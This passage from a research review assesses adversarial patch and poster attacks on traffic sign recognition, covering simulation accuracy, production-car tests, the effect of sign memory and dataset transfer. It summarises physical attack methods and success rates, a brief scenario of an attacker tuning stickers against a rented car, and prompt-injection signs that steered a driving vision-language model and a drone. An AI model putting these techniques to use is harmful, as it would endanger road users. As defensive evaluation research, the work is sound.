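Several newer studies have examined how to simulate a patch. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed seven real scenes in 3D from photographs, including scenes with a stop sign, a slow sign and a speed limit sign. Yuan and Zhang printed a patch for each object, photographed it from many positions, and compared the results with two simulations from the same positions. One simulation placed the patch in the reconstructed scene, and the other pasted a flat, transformed patch onto the picture. The attacks targeted a classifier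 and counted as successful only if they produced the intended wrong answer.

| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Patch in the 3D scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All positions | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The pasted patch greatly overestimated the attack's success in close views from the side, where the printed patch almost never worked. Averaged over all positions, its estimate was only about 6 points too high, and from more than 3 meters away it was too low. The three-dimensional method was nearly exact on average but gave far too high a success rate at long distances, where the object covers few pixels. Most traffic signs in street photographs are small and distant, so neither simulation has been shown to be accurate in the conditions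 that matter most for REAP.

REAP also pastes flat patches, but it takes the tilt from the visible outline of each sign, so it should avoid the worst errors in views from the side. (Yuan and Zhang list REAP among the benchmarks that photograph real patches. In fact, only its signs are real.)

Yuan and Zhang then tested their method on two newer detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, using 28 driving scenes with traffic signs recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. They computed each patch, which covered 20% of the sign, for a single view and then moved the simulated camera. The patch became less effective as the view changed, and this happened faster than in scenes where the camera circled a single object. The two detectors were vulnerable from different positions, even when the patch worked about equally well on both in the original view. This agrees with the main finding on REAP that success in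 one convenient picture poorly predicts success in others. However, the attack was easier to defeat than a per-class patch because the attacker had prepared for only one scene and one view.

In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) put the attack pattern into a driving simulator before it renders the image, so that the simulated light, fog and rain affect the pattern. They argue that pasting patches on afterward makes attacks look too strong, because the scene's lighting doesn't affect the patch and an error of a few pixels changes its appearance from frame to frame. When they tested three earlier camouflage patterns for cars in varied weather and from moving cameras, all three became less effective. Their system supports newer detectors such as YOLOv11, but these results are for cars in simulated scenes and don't include a success rate for patches on traffic signs.

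## Do results on these datasets predict what happens on the road?

REAP has one photograph of each sign, so a patch needs to fool the detector only once. A car's camera films a sign for seconds, and the software may recognize it in any of dozens of frames. The car may also have a map, and the attacker usually doesn't know which detection model the car uses.

### Three attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They name five models from 2023 and 2024 but report results for four cars under the codes C1 to C4, so readers can't tell which brand did well.

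The researchers rebuilt three hiding attacks: the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, the stop sign method of Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, and a more recent one called FTE. They developed the attacks on COCO, a general photo dataset, for stop signs and on ARTS, a collection of American signs, for speed limit signs. They used neither GTSRB nor LISA for this.

Two of the 30 combinations tested succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved car C2 and the stop sign.

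Each combination got only three runs, all at 5 mph on a rooftop in sunshine. An attack that failed all three could still have a true success rate as high as 71%, so some of the 28 failed attacks might work fairly often. The low speed also made hiding a sign harder. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 meters before a sign, compared with 1.5 seconds at 45 mph, so its camera gets nine times as many chances to detect the sign.

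Some cars also look up speed limits in a digital map, which could show the driver the right limit even if the camera missed the sign. Wang and colleagues ruled this out as the reason the attacks failed. In everyday driving, a map would make attacks harder, at least on permanent signs. It would help less at a construction site, where the signs are newer than the map.

### What if the car remembers the sign?

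Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for 60 seconds after detecting it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization and think it is a major reason the attacks failed. A car needs this memory because a sign leaves the camera's view before the car reaches the place where the driver has to obey it.

Hiding a sign is much harder when the software remembers signs it has already recognized. If it recognizes the sign in one frame and stores it, the attack fails, even if the patch works in every other frame. Stickers that worked in 84.8% of frames would succeed under the majority vote that Eykholt and colleagues expected, but could fail against software with a memory because of the remaining 15%.

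A recognition system's memory of detected signs helps an attack that makes a nonexistent sign appear, because one false detection can keep that sign on the dashboard for a minute.

The usual attack success rate counts individual images, so it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds against a system that remembers what it has detected. Wang and colleagues propose two metrics for the whole system, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which estimate how likely an attack is to succeed against such a system over an entire approach to a sign.

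A simplified calculation shows why the two kinds of attack need different formulas. Suppose the software checks *n* frames, a single detection is enough to store a sign, and the attack works in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding the sign = pⁿ

chance of making a sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten frames, this gives:

| Success rate per frame | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
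|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

With one frame, both formulas give *p*. Additional frames can only lower the chance of hiding a sign and raise the chance of making one appear. Wang and colleagues conclude on their project page that hiding is in theory never easier than appearing, and that the gap can exceed 90 percentage points.

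The table exaggerates the effect because frames of the same sign are not independent. In the extreme case, where a sticker works in every frame of a sign or in none, the chance of hiding the sign is *p* regardless of the number of frames. Real systems may also require several detections before they store a sign, which would make it easier to hide a sign and harder to make a false one appear than the table suggests.

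The published attacks still score much lower on the new metric. Wang and colleagues report white-box success rates of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% under the old metric, and 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2% under the new one. For attacks computed on one model and tested on another, the new metric lowers the rate from 39.1% to 12.6%.

The transfer figure is the best one to compare with the cars' results, since the researchers had no access to the cars' models. It is 12.6%, fairly close to the 6.67% they measured on the road, and with only 30 combinations the difference could easily be chance. Memory and an unfamiliar model together may therefore explain most of the failures. But one close match with a small set of results isn't yet enough evidence that the metric can predict others.

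### Signs that aren't there

If memory helps appearing attacks, they should work better on production cars than hiding attacks did. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which shares two authors with the study of the four cars, tested this with DiffSign. This method uses an image generator to draw a picture that looks to people like graffiti or an advertisement, then adjusts the picture until a detector (YOLOv5, trained on COCO and TT100K) identifies it as a traffic sign.

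The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and drove two production cars past them ten times in each scenario, with the poster either ahead of the car or off to the side. On one car the poster was meant to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit, and on the other for a "children crossing" sign. A passenger in the back watched the displays. Between drives, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was empty, so that one success wouldn't be counted several times.

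The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of the drives, which would fit one failure in 30 or 40 drives. This attack was much more reliable than those on the four cars, but the evidence covers only two cars and two sign types, a limitation acknowledged in the study. The passenger recorded what the car displayed, not whether it slowed down. The researchers tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs.

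The road test couldn't include a stop sign because one of the two cars doesn't recognize stop signs. A sticker that hides a stop sign would make no difference to that car, however often the sticker works on LISA.

The posters also worked in many individual frames, so their success doesn't depend on memory alone. In outdoor videos, YOLOv5 detected the false speed limit in more than 96% of frames by day and by night. For the false stop sign, the rate was 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night. According to the study, even the night-time attack would succeed every time against a system with a memory, which fits the calculation above.

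DiffSign also has the advantage of transferring well between models. The researchers compared it with an appearing attack that Zhao and colleagues had developed earlier, pasting both into 1,000 digital scenes for each of eight detectors. The earlier attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was made for but between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time on the other seven. DiffSign averaged 82.7% over all eight, and its lowest rate was 42%. Depending on the attack, a high success rate on one known model may therefore be almost useless for predicting success on an unknown one. The study can't explain why DiffSign transfers so well.

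Like appearing attacks, attacks that make a car misread a sign have fooled a production car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) extended the method that Sitawarin and colleagues had used against their GTSRB classifier. Its altered speed limit signs, printed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Wang and colleagues did not test misreading attacks, and it is unclear how the cars they studied would handle a sign that looks like one speed limit from far away and another from close up.

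An experiment can use a real car without attacking the car's own software. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a Tesla Model Y drove toward a sign painted with fluorescent ink, which an ultraviolet lamp made visible to the camera. But a separate dashcam recorded the video, and academic models analyzed it on a computer. The attack hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 91.6% of frames when the ambient light was 200 lux, but in only 31.5% at 3,000 lux, the brightest level tested. The DiffSign researchers measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine, so the hiding attack would probably be weaker still in ordinary daylight, even under cloud.

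### Unfamiliar countries and rare signs

A recognizer may also fail without any attack if the signs differ from those it was trained on. The best recent data on this come from TS-1M, introduced in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. This dataset combines more than 20 sign datasets, including GTSRB, LISA and MTSD, with other pictures from the internet, and sorts the signs into 454 types.

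About 293,000 of the 1,267,558 images in TS-1M are copies that a program rotated, brightened, blurred or otherwise altered, which leaves roughly 975,000 originals. The study's main text describes the copies as training images only, but its supplement mentions augmentation "of the entire dataset". If the test set also contains copies, it has fewer independent images than its size suggests.

To test transfer, the researchers chose ten of the source datasets and trained each network ten times. Each time, they left out one dataset and all other images from its region, then tested the network on that dataset. The table compares the results with those on the ordinary test set for ResNet-50 and CLIP, a network first trained to match pictures with written descriptions.

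| Test images | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TS-1M test set | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Ten datasets, each left out of training with its region | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Sign types with fewer than 40 test images | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |

Leaving out the dataset and its region lowers ResNet-50's score by 3.6 percentage points and CLIP's by 1.8. Both figures are rough estimates, because the two rows use different test images.

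On GTSRB alone, ResNet-50 recognized 94.9% of the signs after training without GTSRB or other German images. An earlier version of the study gives 99.9% for the same network, apparently because GTSRB images were still in the training data. That is an error rate of less than 0.1%, compared with about 5% without them. A near-perfect GTSRB score therefore depends partly on training with pictures from the same collection.

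On MTSD, ResNet-50 scored 85.0%, compared with 85.5% in the earlier version. Because MTSD's images come from all over the world, the researchers could leave out the dataset but not its region, so the network was still trained on signs from the same countries. The score is low in both versions, which suggests that MTSD is difficult for other reasons, such as the inconsistent labels and redundant sign types that the study mentions.

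ResNet-50 loses more accuracy on rare signs than on unfamiliar datasets. Its accuracy is nearly 9 percentage points lower on sign types with fewer than 40 test images than on the whole test set. Judging by the sizes of the training and test sets, such a type has fewer than about 180 training images, including altered copies. CLIP loses only 2.4 points. Its earlier training on pictures and text may help, but according to the study, the networks also differ in design and in how the researchers trained them.

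These figures are all for clean crops. TS-1M doesn't measure attacks, and it leaves detection, video and complete systems to future work. A network that classifies foreign or rare signs with less confidence might also be easier to fool with a sticker, but nobody appears to have tested this on TS-1M.

### Driving models that read

Some newer experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take camera images and answer questions about them in words. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls these models' robustness to printed patches a major concern. A much simpler attack is to write an instruction on a board.

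*CHAI* (2025) attacked DriveLM, a vision-language driving model, with a sign that said "Turn izquierda", half English and half Spanish. The model answered that the car should turn left. In a simulated city, a "Safe to land" sign on a dangerous roof diverted a drone to that roof in 92% of runs.

GTSRB and LISA can't be used to measure the danger from such signs, because classifiers trained on them choose from a fixed list of official signs, none of which means "obey whatever is written here". MTSD's street scenes include direction and information signs, but its annotators drew boxes around them without recording their text.

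Computed patches have had less success on these models. *PhysPatch* (2025) tried to make several of them answer as if a patch were a speed limit sign. On GPT-4o, released in 2024, it succeeded on 35 of 100 sampled images, compared with 30 for an earlier attack. That difference is too small to show that the new attack is better. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, so neither result is much use for predicting how a system built today would respond.

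### Do the datasets overstate or understate the danger?

The case that these datasets overstate attack success on the road is strongest for hiding attacks. Three published methods mostly failed on the four cars. REAP gives lower success rates than tests on drawn signs, but it still counts a sign as missed after a single photograph. A car that remembers the signs it has detected would have many more chances to find that sign, which may explain the failures.

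But an attacker with a particular car in mind would face the success rate on that car, not the average over cars. The 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked, while at least one attack worked on one of the four cars, or 25%. Someone who wanted to fool C2 could buy or rent one, try different stickers in a parking lot, and put only the successful one on a real stop sign. The 28 failed combinations would not matter to that person. The attacker wouldn't need to know how the model works, and a sticker that worked on one C2 would probably work on others with the same software, until an update changed it.

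The average is more relevant for someone who puts a sticker on a sign without caring which cars it affects. Most passing cars would probably still recognize the sign.

Appearing attacks, which make a detector report a sign that isn't there, are the clearest case where these datasets could understate the danger. Studies using GTSRB, LISA and REAP mostly test whether a model misses or misnames a real sign. Causing those errors may be harder when a car remembers signs it has already detected, while the few tests on production cars suggest that a false sign can work almost every time. A detector's false alarm rate on clean MTSD images wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the billboards in those photographs weren't designed to fool a neural network.
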